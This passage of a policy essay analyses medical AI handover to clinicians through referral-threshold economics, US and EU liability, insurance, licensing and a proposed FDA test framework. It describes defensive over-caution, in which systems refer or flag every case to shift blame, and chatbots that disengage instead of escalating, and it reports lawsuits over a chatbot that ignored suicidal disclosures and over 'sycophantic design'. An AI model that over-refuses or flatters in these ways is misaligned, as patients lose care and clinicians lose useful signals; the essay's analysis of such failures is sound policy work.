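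The JAMA paper's evidence for this last point came mainly from two reviews. A 2024 meta-analysis pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. People working with AI did better than people alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI by itself. The JAMA paper offered two explanations. The first is *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate, which is strongest among highly trained experts. The second is deskilling, in which doctors who rely on AI get worse at the task they are supposed to check.

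Emanuel gave Southwick a simple version of the argument. If the AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who corrects it is more likely to introduce an error than to remove one. This is easy to check. Let *p* be the AI's chance of error, as before. Suppose that the reviewing doctor fixes a share *c* of the AI's wrong answers and spoils a share *w* of its right ones. The error rate after review is

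*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*w*,

which is lower than *p* only when *pc* > (1 − *p*)*w*. If *p* is 0.1% and the doctor fixes half of the errors, review does harm as soon as the doctor wrongly overrules more than about one right answer in 2,000. Few doctors are likely to be so restrained, so Emanuel is right about a system that accurate.

His conclusion does not extend to every form of handover, because *p* differs between patients. Take the earlier group of 1,000, in which the AI's chance of error is 0.5% for 800 patients, 3% for 150 and 15% for 50. Suppose again that the doctor fixes half of the wrong answers, and spoils 2% of the right ones:

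| Arrangement | Expected errors |
|---|---|
| AI decides alone | 16 |
| Doctor reviews all 1,000 cases | 28 |
| Doctor reviews only the 50 riskiest cases | 13 |

The doctor is equally skilled in both arrangements with review. Reviewing everyone does harm because the AI is nearly always right for most patients, so the doctor has far more chances to spoil a correct answer than to fix a wrong one. Reviewing only the riskiest patients helps if the AI can identify them. If it mistakenly sent the doctor 50 of the safest patients, there would be about 17 errors, slightly more than with no review.

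The JAMA argument is therefore strong against requiring a clinician to approve every output, which is close to what Public Citizen and its co-signatories asked for, but much weaker against requiring the system to hand over the cases it is likely to get wrong. Emanuel is also open to regulation. According to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, he has joined Alon Bergman and Robert Wachter in endorsing treating clinical AI like a human clinician, who needs a licence and supervision.

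### When handing over to a less accurate doctor helps

If the system defers only the cases where its own chance of error, *p*, is higher than the doctor's, *q*, accuracy rises, even if the doctor is wrong more often on average. Deferring to such a doctor lowers accuracy if the system chooses the cases at random.

The 2023 study of chest X-rays found tentative evidence of this pattern, with accuracy highest when the AI passed its uncertain cases to physicians who were less accurate than it on average. Some of the research reviewed in JAMA suggests which cases these might be. Medical Economics reported that physicians still matched or beat AI in a few recent studies, including on cases with atypical features and on paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes. A system that is excellent on average could usefully hand over patients like these.

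*q* can also rise faster than *p* on hard cases, and then the AI should keep even those it is unsure about. A law that required a system to defer whenever its confidence fell below, say, 80% would ignore *q*, and for some tasks it would move patients to a worse decision-maker.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system

In October 2026 Microsoft published the largest recent comparison of AI and doctors, a study in Science of its Diagnostic Orchestrator, MAI-DxO. The system is a panel of AI "doctors" that each propose a diagnosis, then debate and choose further tests before agreeing on an answer. The researchers tested it on 304 very difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. MAI-DxO started with only part of each case and had to ask questions, order tests, each with an estimated price, and decide when it knew enough to commit to a diagnosis. Generalist physicians worked through simulated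 cases in the same way.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reported that MAI-DxO was right on 83% of the very hard cases, against 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases it scored 80%, against 47% for physicians. These results answer part of an earlier criticism. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) objected to a preliminary version in which 21 physicians scored 20% without textbooks or colleagues. In the published study, physicians without references scored 22%, according to a Korean news report, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). References therefore helped physicians considerably, as Carvalho and colleagues would have expected, but they still scored far below MAI-DxO.

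The averages still do not determine which cases MAI-DxO should hand over. Physicians with references were wrong on 64% of the hard cases. If they were equally likely to be wrong on each one, handing a case to them would improve accuracy only when the AI's chance of error was above 64%. The equivalent threshold for the emergency cases is 53%. MAI-DxO might have very few cases above these thresholds. But physicians are not equally likely to be wrong on each case, so finding the cases where a doctor would have done better requires comparing *p* and *q* case by case. The study also did not test handover, because each case ended with a diagnosis.

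The right *q* also depends on who receives the case. According to the Korean report, which cited TechCrunch, specialists or teams of doctors handle such difficult cases in real hospitals, while the study compared the AI with internists and general practitioners. A generalist's 64% error rate could make handover look pointless even if a specialist would have diagnosed the patient correctly.

### From simulated patients to real ones

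EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) pointed out that Microsoft's simulation did not show how patients would fare. Microsoft has arranged a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to find out. The cardiologist Eric Topol criticized the JAMA article on similar grounds, writing on X that AI's superiority "remains unproven" because the studies did not involve real-world medicine.

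In an exchange with Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, the JAMA authors conceded that they needed more real-world studies but defended their existing evidence. Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, accepted that AI often beats doctors when given curated facts, but he doubted that patients know which facts to supply. He cited an Oxford study in which AI was much worse at diagnosis when laypeople described the case than when it received a clinical vignette.

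Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied that the laypeople in that study were describing someone else's illness. One participant, given the case of a patient with the worst headache of their life, told the AI only about a bad headache. The criticism is fair, but it does not establish that real patients would do better. Someone with a real headache may not mention a stiff neck because it seems irrelevant.

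Their better evidence was a study of 461 real visits, in which an AI questioned patients through an online chat and then recommended treatment. The physicians who saw the patients had access to the AI's recommendations but still made worse ones. This is strong evidence that AI's advantage isn't limited to tidy, artificial cases. Better recommendations may not produce healthier patients, though. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* describes a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics where AI support improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on treatment failure.

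Some physicians want to keep doctors in charge even if AI becomes more accurate. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarised an article by Parsons and Rodman, who argued that AI cannot take on the work of weighing a patient's circumstances, accepting risk and taking responsibility for the outcome. Their argument is about responsibility, so accuracy figures cannot refute it. It is most persuasive for decisions such as whether a frail patient should have surgery, and less persuasive for renewing a long-standing prescription.

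### Delay and missing clinicians

A mandate can also harm patients by making them wait. In a randomised trial from 2023, cited in the JAMA paper, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose physicians made the adjustments. A rule that sent every adjustment to a doctor could remove much of that gain.

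Where clinicians are scarce, a referred patient may never see one. If one referred patient in five never reaches a clinician, and one in ten of those suffers the $20,000 harm because of it, while clinicians err 1% of the time with the rest, the chance of a bad result after a referral is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%. Adding the $60 cost of the referral, which is 0.3% of $20,000, gives a threshold of 3.1%, up from 1.3% in the original example. The 150 patients for whom the AI has a 3% chance of error are now better off with the AI, while the 50 patients at 15% should still go to a clinician.

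Shortages are therefore a good reason not to set one national threshold, since the best rule for Boston may be wrong for a rural county, but a poor reason to drop handover altogether. An AI that keeps a case may also be unable to treat it. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, answered a question about autonomous AI with the example of an emergency room patient with chest pain. Software that recognises a possible heart attack still can't open the blocked artery.

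### A lighter alternative

In their proposal for Paragon, Coleman and Pencina try to improve safety without these drawbacks. They worry that badly designed rules would delay new devices and raise compliance costs where patients are not in danger. But they would still keep the FDA's premarket review, which they consider necessary but insufficient, and add checks after sale for a limited set of devices. The checks would cover devices whose outputs can vary for identical inputs and whose errors could cause meaningful harm.

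Coleman and Pencina propose two kinds of check. For devices that change as they take in new data, the hospital would periodically repeat the manufacturer's original tests, at longer intervals if the results remained stable. For devices whose programming makes their outputs vary, they prefer continuous monitoring. The hospital's electronic record system would collect wrong outputs and signs of declining performance, including malfunctions that had not harmed anyone. Hospitals with the same device would pool anonymised results in a shared registry, which would alert the manufacturer and the FDA to problems. Participation would be voluntary, and the FDA would set broad goals.

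Pooling data across hospitals would make Califf's problem more manageable. No single hospital can easily follow 13,000 patients on one product, but ten hospitals could follow 1,300 each. Someone would still have to determine whether the AI was right about each patient, and companies with bad results would have the most reason to stay out of a voluntary scheme.

The bigger difficulty is that the proposal would test for inconsistency, while the economic case for regulation is that the referral threshold may be consistently too high. A device that reliably refers patients above a 6% threshold, when 1.3% would be best, might never qualify for extra checks, and could pass them every time if it did. Products based on language models would probably qualify for monitoring because their outputs vary, and the registry could detect missed handovers if hospitals recorded which cases the software did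 not hand over and what happened to those patients. But there may be no hospital record for a chatbot that people use at home.

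## The case for liability and insurance instead of design rules

Someone harmed by a chatbot at home may never appear in a hospital registry, but they or their family can sue. Supporters of liability would rely on the threat of lawsuits instead of design rules. If developers had to pay for all the harm their systems cause, they would have a reason to find the best referral threshold themselves, and no regulator would have to choose one. Each developer could also adjust its threshold to local conditions, which a single national rule would not account for.

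Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability works better when companies know more than regulators about the risks they create, and that regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for all the harm they might do or would often escape a lawsuit. All of these conditions apply to medical AI to some extent, so the choice depends on how often injured patients can win in court and whom they can collect from.

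### Who pays now

In the United States, a patient injured after a clinician used AI would usually sue the clinician for malpractice. The patient must prove that the clinician fell below the standard of a competent colleague and that this caused the injury. A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence, and patients can also sue it for its own carelessness in choosing or supervising equipment.

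To sue the developer, the patient normally has to bring a product liability claim, arguing that the product's design was defective or its warnings inadequate. Some of these claims are *strict*, meaning that the patient need not prove carelessness. Developers have had a good defence against strict claims, though. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that strict liability applies to products, and courts have typically treated software as a service.

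Two other rules protect some developers. Under the *learned intermediary* doctrine, the maker of a drug or device usually meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who is responsible for telling the patient. Since the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in Riegel v. Medtronic, federal law has blocked most state-law claims about the design of devices that passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. Most AI devices reached the market through a less demanding review, and this protection generally does not apply to them.

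Contracts can then shift liability again. The Alabama developer escaped liability for its heart-screening tool in 2023 because of its licence terms. Vendors' contracts may also contain indemnification clauses, under which one side promises to cover the other's legal costs and damages. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that these clauses are a target of the liability framework the AMA published in October 2026. The framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems.

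Buyers with enough bargaining power can use contracts to shift liability back to the developer. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a set of slides on the website of a malpractice insurance programme, advises them to take advantage of a buyer's market by asking the developer for indemnification, adequate insurance, help with monitoring, and an agreement that the disclaimers in its terms of service won't apply. A large hospital group might get all of these, but a patient who taps "I agree" on a phone gets none. Courts do sometimes refuse to enforce such disclaimers. In Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California (1963), for example, California's Supreme Court threw out a release from negligence liability that a hospital had required a patient to sign on admission.

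### Chatbots as defective products

The lawsuit that has most weakened the software defence involved an alleged failure to escalate. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI, a chatbot that plays fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the boy had told the chatbot about his depression and suicidal thoughts, and it neither raised an alert nor suggested that he seek real-world help.

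The company argued that strict liability could not apply because its chatbot was software rather than a tangible good. A federal court in Florida rejected that argument on May 21, 2025, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* recounts. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) emphasises that the judge distinguished design from content. The mother could sue over how the company had built the chatbot to interact with users, but not over the ideas expressed in particular messages. A referral threshold is a design choice, so the reasoning would extend to a medical chatbot that refers too few cases.

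McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) see the ruling as part of a wider shift from treating AI as a service to treating it as a product. The ruling is only one trial judge's decision, made before anyone had proved the facts, and the court declined to certify the question for an early appeal. Ten months later, *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* still called it unclear whether courts would extend strict liability to language models.

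Plaintiffs in a consolidated California action allege that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequate safety testing, according to the National Law Review. They blame its "sycophantic design" and lack of safety features for harm to users. Plaintiffs in such suits argue that safer designs were available, such as firm refusals or a chatbot that automatically disengages in a crisis. Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims*, which takes the defence's side, predicts that the outcome of these claims will depend on evidence that such alternatives were feasible.

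This gives legal weight to Goodman and Morgan's technical claim. If developers already know how to build systems that recognise doubtful cases, a patient's lawyer can cite those methods as the safer design that the defendant left out. But some of the designs in these lawsuits would not suit medicine. A chatbot that disengages from a suicidal user avoids saying something harmful, but it does not escalate the case and may leave the user alone. Courts could therefore reward systems for refusing to continue when they should have handed the patient over to a person.

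### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) explicitly covers software, including AI systems, so judges will no longer need to debate whether software is a product. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces.

Under the new directive a manufacturer is liable without fault, but the injured person must prove the injury, a defect, and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive makes proof easier in several ways:

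- Once a patient has a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not comply, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely.

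The company can rebut each presumption.

Suppose a symptom chatbot tells a diabetic man with chest pain to rest, and he has a heart attack that evening. If the company knew that its system often misjudged people with diabetes and never told users, he could argue that the missing warning made the product defective. If he complains that the chatbot failed to escalate his case, he would argue that people are entitled to expect a medical chatbot to send someone like him to emergency care. He could ask the court for the system's logs, its confidence in that answer and its test results on similar patients.

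A single miss would probably not be enough to establish liability, because even a well-designed system keeps some cases that it should have handed over. In the running example, the best possible threshold still leaves four expected errors among the 800 patients the AI keeps. Evidence that the company had set its threshold far too high, or had never checked calibration near it, would be more persuasive. Disclosure could give patients this evidence, which hospitals struggle to get before they buy a system.

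The directive also blocks two ways developers can avoid liability under US law. Companies cannot use a contract to exclude their liability to the injured person, so terms like those in the Alabama case would not protect them. A manufacturer also owes the patient no less when someone else, such as a doctor, contributed to the injury, although it may be able to recover part of the money from that person. But the developer is liable only if the product is defective, so it owes nothing if a system without defects hands a case over properly and the doctor then makes a mistake.

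A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped patients with fault-based claims by giving them rights to evidence about high-risk AI and a presumption linking a defendant's fault to the AI's output. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal matters less for handover than it might seem, because the proposal assumed that ordinary negligence law could deal with cases in which a clinician acts on AI advice. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, criticised this assumption for glossing over complications, such as the fact that clinicians may have no way to examine the statistical patterns behind the advice.

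### The doctor who disagrees with the software

How doctors handle a case that an AI hands over to them depends partly on how they expect a court to judge their decision. If ignoring an accurate AI were automatically negligent, a doctor who received a doubtful case would be wise to accept the software's suggestion, and the handover would achieve little. The law professor Michael Froomkin and colleagues predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would eventually require the use of demonstrably superior machines for some diagnoses.

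Berz, a legal academic at Oxford, argued that doctors do not breach their duty just by not following a system that outperforms the average physician. Under English law, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what they did, provided that opinion has a logical basis. A system's better average performance does not settle whether a decision was reasonable for a particular patient, because the doctor may not know whether the training data included similar patients. In her view, a duty to use or rely on AI arises only when an institution has validated the system and doctors have enough information to interpret its outputs.

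The law is stricter about some missed referrals. Berz cited the 1999 English case Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority as an example of courts finding a failure to refer indefensible even though serious harm was unlikely. This matches the threshold formula, in which severe harm justifies referral even when the chance of error is small.

Berz also proposed that when a party fails to preserve or disclose information it controls, the court be allowed to infer that the information would have hurt that party's case. A developer would then gain nothing by keeping no record of its system's confidence. Her article concerns English law and leaves out generative AI, so it is only an indirect guide to how an American court would treat a doctor who overrules a language model.

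### How liability can make systems too cautious

Making developers pay has a drawback because they control which cases the system keeps. In the example of the 1,000 patients, if the developer pays for all the harm from errors in cases its AI keeps, but only for the $60 referral once a clinician takes over, its referral threshold is 0.3%.

The AI has a 0.5% chance of error even with the safest 800 patients, so the developer refers everyone. The developer saves $32,000 compared with referring only the 200 riskier patients, but the total cost to everyone rises from $132,000 to $260,000, more than the $183,000 under weak liability. Patients are also less safe, because clinicians err in 1% of cases, twice as often as the AI with the safest group.

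| Harm the developer pays for | Threshold | Patients referred | Expected errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of harm in cases the AI keeps | 6% | 50 | 9 | $183,000 |
| All harm in cases the AI keeps | 0.3% | 1,000 | 10 | $260,000 |
| All harm, including harm after handover | 1.3% | 200 | 6 | $132,000 |

Doctors face a similar temptation to practice *defensive medicine*, ordering tests or referrals mainly to avoid being sued. Defensive over-escalation would be the software equivalent, but one setting could apply it to every user at once.

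In the last row, the developer is also liable for mistakes that clinicians make after a handover. It then compares *pL* with *R* + *qL*, as someone counting everybody's costs would. The developer does not need to bear all of the harm after handover to make good referral decisions. In the example, a developer that pays in full for harm in the cases it keeps will stop referring the safest 800 once it bears just over a fifth of the harm after handover.

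It may seem unfair to charge a software company for a doctor's mistake, and a doctor who never had to pay might become less careful. One solution is to have a single organisation pay for the doctors' errors, the AI's errors and the doctors' time. A hospital in that position has a strong financial reason to want the 1.3% threshold, and can write it into the contract if it knows how to test for it. A telehealth company that runs the chatbot and employs the doctors could be in the same position.

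Negligence rules are another option. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula under which someone is at fault if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. If a court applied that test accurately, a developer with a threshold of 1.3% would owe nothing for its remaining errors and would pay only $12,000 for referrals. A developer that used 6% would save $9,000 on referrals but owe $90,000 for the 4.5 expected errors among patients it should have referred. Developers would also have no reason to refer everyone, since that would cost $60,000.

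However, the court would have to work out the right threshold, and it would need the same information about *p*, *q* and *R* as a regulator. Liability was attractive mainly because nobody in government would have to do this. Still, a judge would do it for one product and with the company's own records, which is easier than writing a rule for every clinic in the country.

Partial liability could also produce the right result by luck. If the developer pays only for harm in the cases its AI keeps, paying any share between just over 10% and 60% leads it to refer the 200 patients who should be referred. A legislature could hardly aim for that range, because it changes with the product and the price of a referral.

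### Flags that move the blame

An uncertainty flag can cost a developer even less than a referral, and almost nothing if the hospital pays for the doctor's time. If the flag also makes the doctor legally responsible for what follows, the developer is best off flagging every case.

The developer would then look cautious while telling doctors very little. Flagging the 200 riskiest patients would mark 12 of the AI's 16 expected errors, so 6% of flagged cases would contain a mistake. If all 1,000 were flagged, only 1.6% would contain one, and the doctor would not know which cases to check first. The familiar notice that AI can make mistakes and users should consult a professional is a flag on every case.

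Even a selective flag may give a doctor responsibility without the means to act on it. Bettelheim reported that the AMA has raised the possibility of an AI making a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, when the physician may have no way to check the inputs. A flag would be useful if it identified the missing result, but a warning of only "low confidence" might mainly help the developer defend against lawsuits.

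Courts could limit this by asking whether a flag was an adequate warning. A developer would get legal credit for flagging a case only if the system's flags separated risky cases from safe ones and showed the clinician what was in doubt. This would not require new law, because the learned intermediary doctrine already applies only if the doctor was adequately warned. But a judge would have to look at how the system flagged all its cases, not just the one in the lawsuit.

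### What doctors and hospitals are asking for

The FDA (2026) asked for comments by October 19 on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI, and received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups, whose members would receive these flags, asked the agency to make technology companies responsible for the devices' safety and performance. The groups argued that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools.

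The economic argument for putting responsibility on developers is sound, because a developer can look up the threshold setting, while hospitals struggle to detect a careless one. Pennic (2026) reports in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* that ATA Action, a telemedicine lobby group, also called for manufacturer accountability. Its support is notable because telemedicine companies are likely to be among the first to let AI act without a doctor.

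In November the AMA went further, asking for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible for harmful errors. AuntMinnie's *MGMA urges HHS to establish guardrails for AI adoption* reports that the Medical Group Management Association took a similar view, saying that policy should not shift liability onto practices for technology developed elsewhere.

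Hospitals and device makers would each prefer that someone else pay for monitoring clinical AI. Hospitals generally want developers to monitor performance, while AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach and avoid monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. They split the same way in an earlier round of FDA comments, when medical groups said manufacturers should handle reporting and device companies opposed new requirements, according to MedTech Dive.

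The FDA cannot grant everything the providers want. It can require a manufacturer to test and monitor a device, but state courts and legislatures decide who pays damages. The October comments are therefore closer to a request for regulation than to an argument for replacing it with liability. The AMA's proposed shield would change who pays, but it could weaken handover if it protected doctors who ignored a clear and specific flag. Its effect would depend heavily on whether "used as intended" includes checking the flagged cases.

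### Insurers as private regulators

Insurance could turn the distant risk of a lawsuit into a regular premium. A malpractice insurer that covers an AI product has to estimate how often it will pay claims, so it has reason to ask for test results, records of cases the AI should have handed to a clinician but didn't, and notice of major updates. Unlike a patient or a small clinic, it can refuse to do business without that information. It can also charge more for a riskier product or decline to cover it.

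If every error led to full compensation, a developer with a 6% threshold would cost its insurer $90 more per patient than one with a 1.3% threshold. The lower threshold adds only $9 per patient in referral costs, so a premium that reflected the difference would give the first developer a strong reason to adopt it. If injured patients recovered only 5% of the harm, the difference in premiums would shrink to $4.50, and the higher threshold would be cheaper. Insurance can pass on the financial pressure that courts create, but it cannot add much to it.

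Premiums also have to be higher for careless products than for careful ones. If an insurer charged every developer a similar premium, buying insurance would weaken the incentive for caution, because the insurer would pay for the errors. Insurers usually learn about risk from past claims, but autonomous medical AI has almost none. If 2% of errors led to a claim, the careless developer would need to treat about 59,000 patients before its insurer could expect ten claims. The insurer would do better to demand evidence on handover before issuing the policy.

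NSO's slides show how an insurer or risk manager might assess a tool. They group the factors under the likelihood of an error, the opportunity for a clinician, patient or another system to catch it, the potential for harm, and the potential for redress. The first three match what patients care about. Redress includes whether federal law blocks the patient's claim, how easy negligence would be to prove, and how attractive the case would be to a lawyer. A hospital that used all four to decide where to be careful would worry less about patients who are unlikely to sue.

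Some insurers would rather not cover the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US industry, introduced optional clauses for general business liability policies that exclude injuries arising from generative AI. A medical AI company would need professional liability cover anyway, but a hospital or start-up that assumed its general policy would pay could find out after an accident that it doesn't. At least one company, Doctronic, has malpractice insurance for its AI. How much caution such insurance encourages depends on the policy's limits, its exclusions and what the insurer checks.

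### Injuries that never become lawsuits

Most negligent medical injuries have never led to a claim. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined New York hospital records from 1984, found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed one. If AI errors followed the same pattern and successful patients recovered exactly what they had lost, a developer would pay for less than 2% of the harm, and in the example its system would refer nobody. The real share could be higher, because people with severe injuries are more likely to sue and a death involving AI attracts attention.

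Small injuries are the least likely to reach court. A lawyer who takes a third of the award would earn less than $7,000 from a $20,000 injury, which may not cover the medical experts' fees. Yet a threshold for flagging cases that is slightly too high could cause thousands of such injuries among patients who don't know one another. Class actions help with some consumer products, but patients' claims are difficult to combine because each illness is different.

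It is also hard to prove that a missed escalation caused harm. In Gregg v Scott, decided by Britain's highest court in 2005, a doctor told a man that his cancerous lump was harmless and did not refer him to a specialist. The delay reduced his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. He lost his case because he would probably not have been cured even with a prompt referral. Many US states would allow some compensation for the lost chance, but under the British rule an AI system could reduce thousands of patients' chances of a cure by the same 17 percentage points without its developer owing any of them damages.

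Delay weakens the incentive further. A cancer may surface years after the chatbot's advice, and a lawsuit takes years more. The developer may have replaced the model several times by then, so a judgment against the old version comes too late to affect its design. The new EU directive generally gives patients ten years from the product's release to bring a claim, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear, but a start-up's investors may have sold their shares long before either deadline.

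Start-ups also cannot pay more in damages than they have. Suppose a faulty update makes a chatbot fail to send 500 patients to hospital when it should, and each suffers $20,000 of harm. The company owes $10 million. If it has only $1 million, bankruptcy limits what it pays to 10% of the damages, however strict the law is. This problem is more serious for AI than for most medical malpractice because a software update can injure hundreds of people in a week, which an individual doctor rarely does.

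Compulsory insurance, as the AMA proposes, would make more of that money available to patients and stop companies from treating bankruptcy as a limit on their losses. It would also let insurers decide which medical AI was safe enough to use, since a developer that could not get cover could not sell its product. Insurers would choose their own tests and would not have to publish them.

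## The case for testing and licensing medical AI as doctors are tested and licensed

Supporters of licensing want AI that does a doctor's work to go through a process similar to medical licensing. They argue that a doctor's licence certifies judgment as well as knowledge, including judgment about when to seek help, so a system that treats patients by itself should have to show the same judgment before it starts and keep showing it afterwards. Medical licensing is also more public than testing by insurers, who would test AI products in private and could each set a different standard. Applicants for a medical licence take a national exam, and a state board can suspend a doctor without waiting for an injured patient to sue.

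Requiring a test and a license would directly change the developer's incentives. A company that bears 5% of the harm from its errors has little financial reason to make its AI refer doubtful cases, but it has a strong reason to pass a test if it can't sell its product otherwise.

### What a doctor's licence certifies

To practise in the United States, most doctors pass a three-step exam, the USMLE, and spend at least a year treating patients under supervision. The exam does little to test whether they hold back when unsure. Most questions are multiple choice, and wrong answers carry no penalty, so examinees who don't know the answer should guess. The exam once included a day with actors playing patients, but the organisers suspended that part in 2020 and dropped it in 2021.

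Supervisors, more than exams, judge whether trainee doctors know their limits. In a 2008 study of teaching hospitals, Tara Kennedy and colleagues found that senior doctors decided how much independence to give trainees partly by whether the trainees recognised their own limits. The comparison with doctors therefore supports supervised practice for medical AI more than it supports an exam. Language models already do very well on medical exam questions, but Boie and colleagues found that high accuracy does not guarantee good calibration.

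### Proposals for an AI licence

In 2024 David Blumenthal, a former national coordinator for health information technology, and Bakul Patel, who had led digital health at the FDA, argued in NEJM AI that regulators should treat generative AI more like a clinician than a device. Device reviewers usually assess a fixed product for a defined use, but a language model, like a doctor, may face almost any question. In 2026 Patel and Blumenthal wrote about the subject again in JAMA Health Forum, and Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published a licensure framework in JAMA. Eric Bressman and colleagues have also argued for licensing, in JAMA Internal Medicine.

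The value of a licence depends on the conditions for getting one. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model state bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. Under the bill, a company could get a provisional two-year licence to diagnose, treat and prescribe through AI, with no human supervising each case. If the state did not decide within 90 days, the company would receive this licence automatically on its own sworn statement. It would get a full licence once the AI performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider." Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions in 2026, but neither passed.

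The bill's standard for a full licence would do little to improve handover, because a system can beat the average doctor and still keep many patients it should have referred. In the example of 1,000 patients, clinicians who saw everyone would make ten errors. A company with the careless 6% threshold would qualify with nine, including errors by the clinicians who received its referrals, even though the best threshold would leave only six.

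The AMA opposes licensing AI as a physician, as it states in *Who can be licensed as a physician?* But it accepts that evidence should be required before AI is given clinical authority, and in October 2026 it published a framework with this requirement (Bruce, 2026, *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*).

The state boards have a more practical problem. In 2024 their national body, the Federation of State Medical Boards, advised them to hold doctors responsible for how they use AI, which does not help when no doctor is involved. The federation set up a workgroup in 2026 and issued recommendations that December. *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* (Landi, 2026) reports that the recommendations call for tighter oversight and accountability for AI that delivers medical services, such as diagnosing a condition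 or renewing a prescription. The recommendations have no force unless individual boards adopt them.

### The FDA's discussion paper

The most detailed plan for testing AI like a doctor comes from the FDA, which does not license doctors. The agency released it on August 18, 2026, in a discussion paper titled *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change of policy, and leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what it describes. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the exercise would inform future guidance.

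The paper grew out of a November 2024 meeting of FDA advisers. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024), the advisers wanted companies to report uncertainty estimates, error rates and the severity of errors before approval. They did not specifically ask for escalation tests, but the FDA has now put escalation first among the things it might test.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives a detailed account. Innolitics is a consultancy that prepares FDA applications for AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in how the agency proceeds. By its account, the FDA would place each function of a product on two axes of risk. One measures how independently the software acts:

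- It gives information without directing anyone, such as a cardiovascular risk score.
- It directs action, for instance by urging a user to go to an emergency department.
- It acts under a clinician's supervision.
- It acts alone.

The other axis measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Advice on hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, even though the software takes no action itself. Among functions that act alone, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The higher a function ranks on both axes, the more evidence the FDA would expect. A developer could not lower a product's ranking by adding "talk to your doctor" to advice that in effect tells the user what to do.

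### Ten things to test

The FDA would first run many test cases through the product without involving patients. It proposes ten elements and would choose among them according to the product's use and risk:

| Group | Element | What the tests would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | S.1 Safety-critical recognition and escalation | Speed of escalation, false reassurance, escalating too little or too much |
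| Safety | S.2 Staying within scope | Manipulation by users, drift in long conversations, needless refusals |
| Safety | S.3 Calibration, uncertainty and clinical deferral | False confidence, including on disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | E.1 Knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
| Clinical proficiency | E.2 Gathering information | Follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too early |
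| Clinical proficiency | E.3 Calculation | Doses, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | E.4 Communication | Clarity, empathy, coercive language, automation bias |
| Generalisability | R.1 Reliability | Repeated runs, rephrased questions, long conversations |
| Generalisability | R.2 Subgroups | Demographic groups, dialects, levels of literacy |
| Agentic conduct | A.1 Acting through tools | Recognising tool errors, checking with a person before irreversible steps |

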